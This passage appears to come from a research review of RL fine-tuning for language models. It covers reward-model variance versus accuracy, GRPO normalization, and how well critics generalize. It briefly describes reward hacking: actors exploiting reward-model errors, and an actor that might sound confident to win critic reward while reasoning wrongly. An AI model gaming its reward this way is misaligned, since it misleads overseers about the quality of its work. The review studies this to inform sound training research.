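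| Reward, good answer | Reward, bad answer | Ranking | Reward variance | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Correct | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | Correct | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but the second gives a gradient 50 times smaller. The training time needed for a given improvement has a proven lower bound that scales as the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so the bound is ten times higher when the variance is a thousand times lower. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps.

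Another theorem covers a simplified actor with a separate parameter for each answer. It shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the actor arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate model can do this by giving one good answer a much higher reward than all the others, even if it ranks the rest wrongly.

Experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model gave similar results. The researchers used an existing reward model to stand in for true human preferences. They trained five reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of the actor's own answer pairs correctly and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. They also made one that ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. The true reward rose much more slowly with this perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one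 of the inaccurate models worked better than training on the true reward.

Accuracy still matters in longer training, because with an inaccurate reward model the true reward stops improving sooner and may fall as the actor exploits the model's errors. A combination of variance and accuracy best predicted early improvement in the true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

Some training methods partly remove the effect of reward size. If a GRPO group contains one good and one bad answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 for both reward models in the table. When all the rewards in a group are nearly equal, the same division can amplify noise, and Wei and colleagues warn that it can give uninformative groups too much weight. They also note that with common optimizers, update size depends little on gradient size. Reward differences can still matter when they are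 much larger for some prompts or answers than for others.

Reward differences could also influence which feature the actor learns first. Razin and colleagues measured rewards, not learned features, so they did not test this.

### Proxies on unfamiliar problems

Shan and colleagues came closest to testing what their critics had learned when they evaluated them on other datasets. The generative critic had about 20% less squared error than the standard critic on problems like those in training, and about half the error on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems, and on GPQA, a set of science questions. This better generalization is consistent with the generative critic relying more on the quality of the reasoning, but it doesn't show which features either critic used.

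Errors on different datasets are also hard to compare. The standard critic's mean squared error was 0.067 on familiar problems and only 0.052 on AIME24. An actor that rarely solves a set of problems is easy to predict. If its average chance of success is 7%, a critic that always outputs 0.07 has a mean squared error of at most 0.065, whatever the individual values are.

Unlike the CoinRun experiments, none of these studies separated a proxy from the intended feature and checked which one the actor and the critic each followed. Researchers could run a comparable test by training both networks on problems where correct steps usually appear in a particular style, then presenting correct and incorrect steps in both that style and an unfamiliar one. They could measure whether the critic's prediction follows the style or the correctness, and whether the actor continues from the step or corrects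 it.

Such a test would also need new Monte Carlo estimates for each partial answer, because an unfamiliar style may make the actor more likely to fail. In that case, a critic that lowers its prediction to match would be predicting accurately rather than following a proxy.

The two parts may become harder to separate if the critic also supplies the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a method that freezes a trained critic, calibrates its predictions and uses them as the actor's only reward. A version that converts the predictions to yes-or-no rewards matched PPO trained with correct answers when responses were limited to 5,120 tokens. But if the critic gives high values to confident wording, the actor can get more reward by sounding confident, even when its reasoning is wrong.
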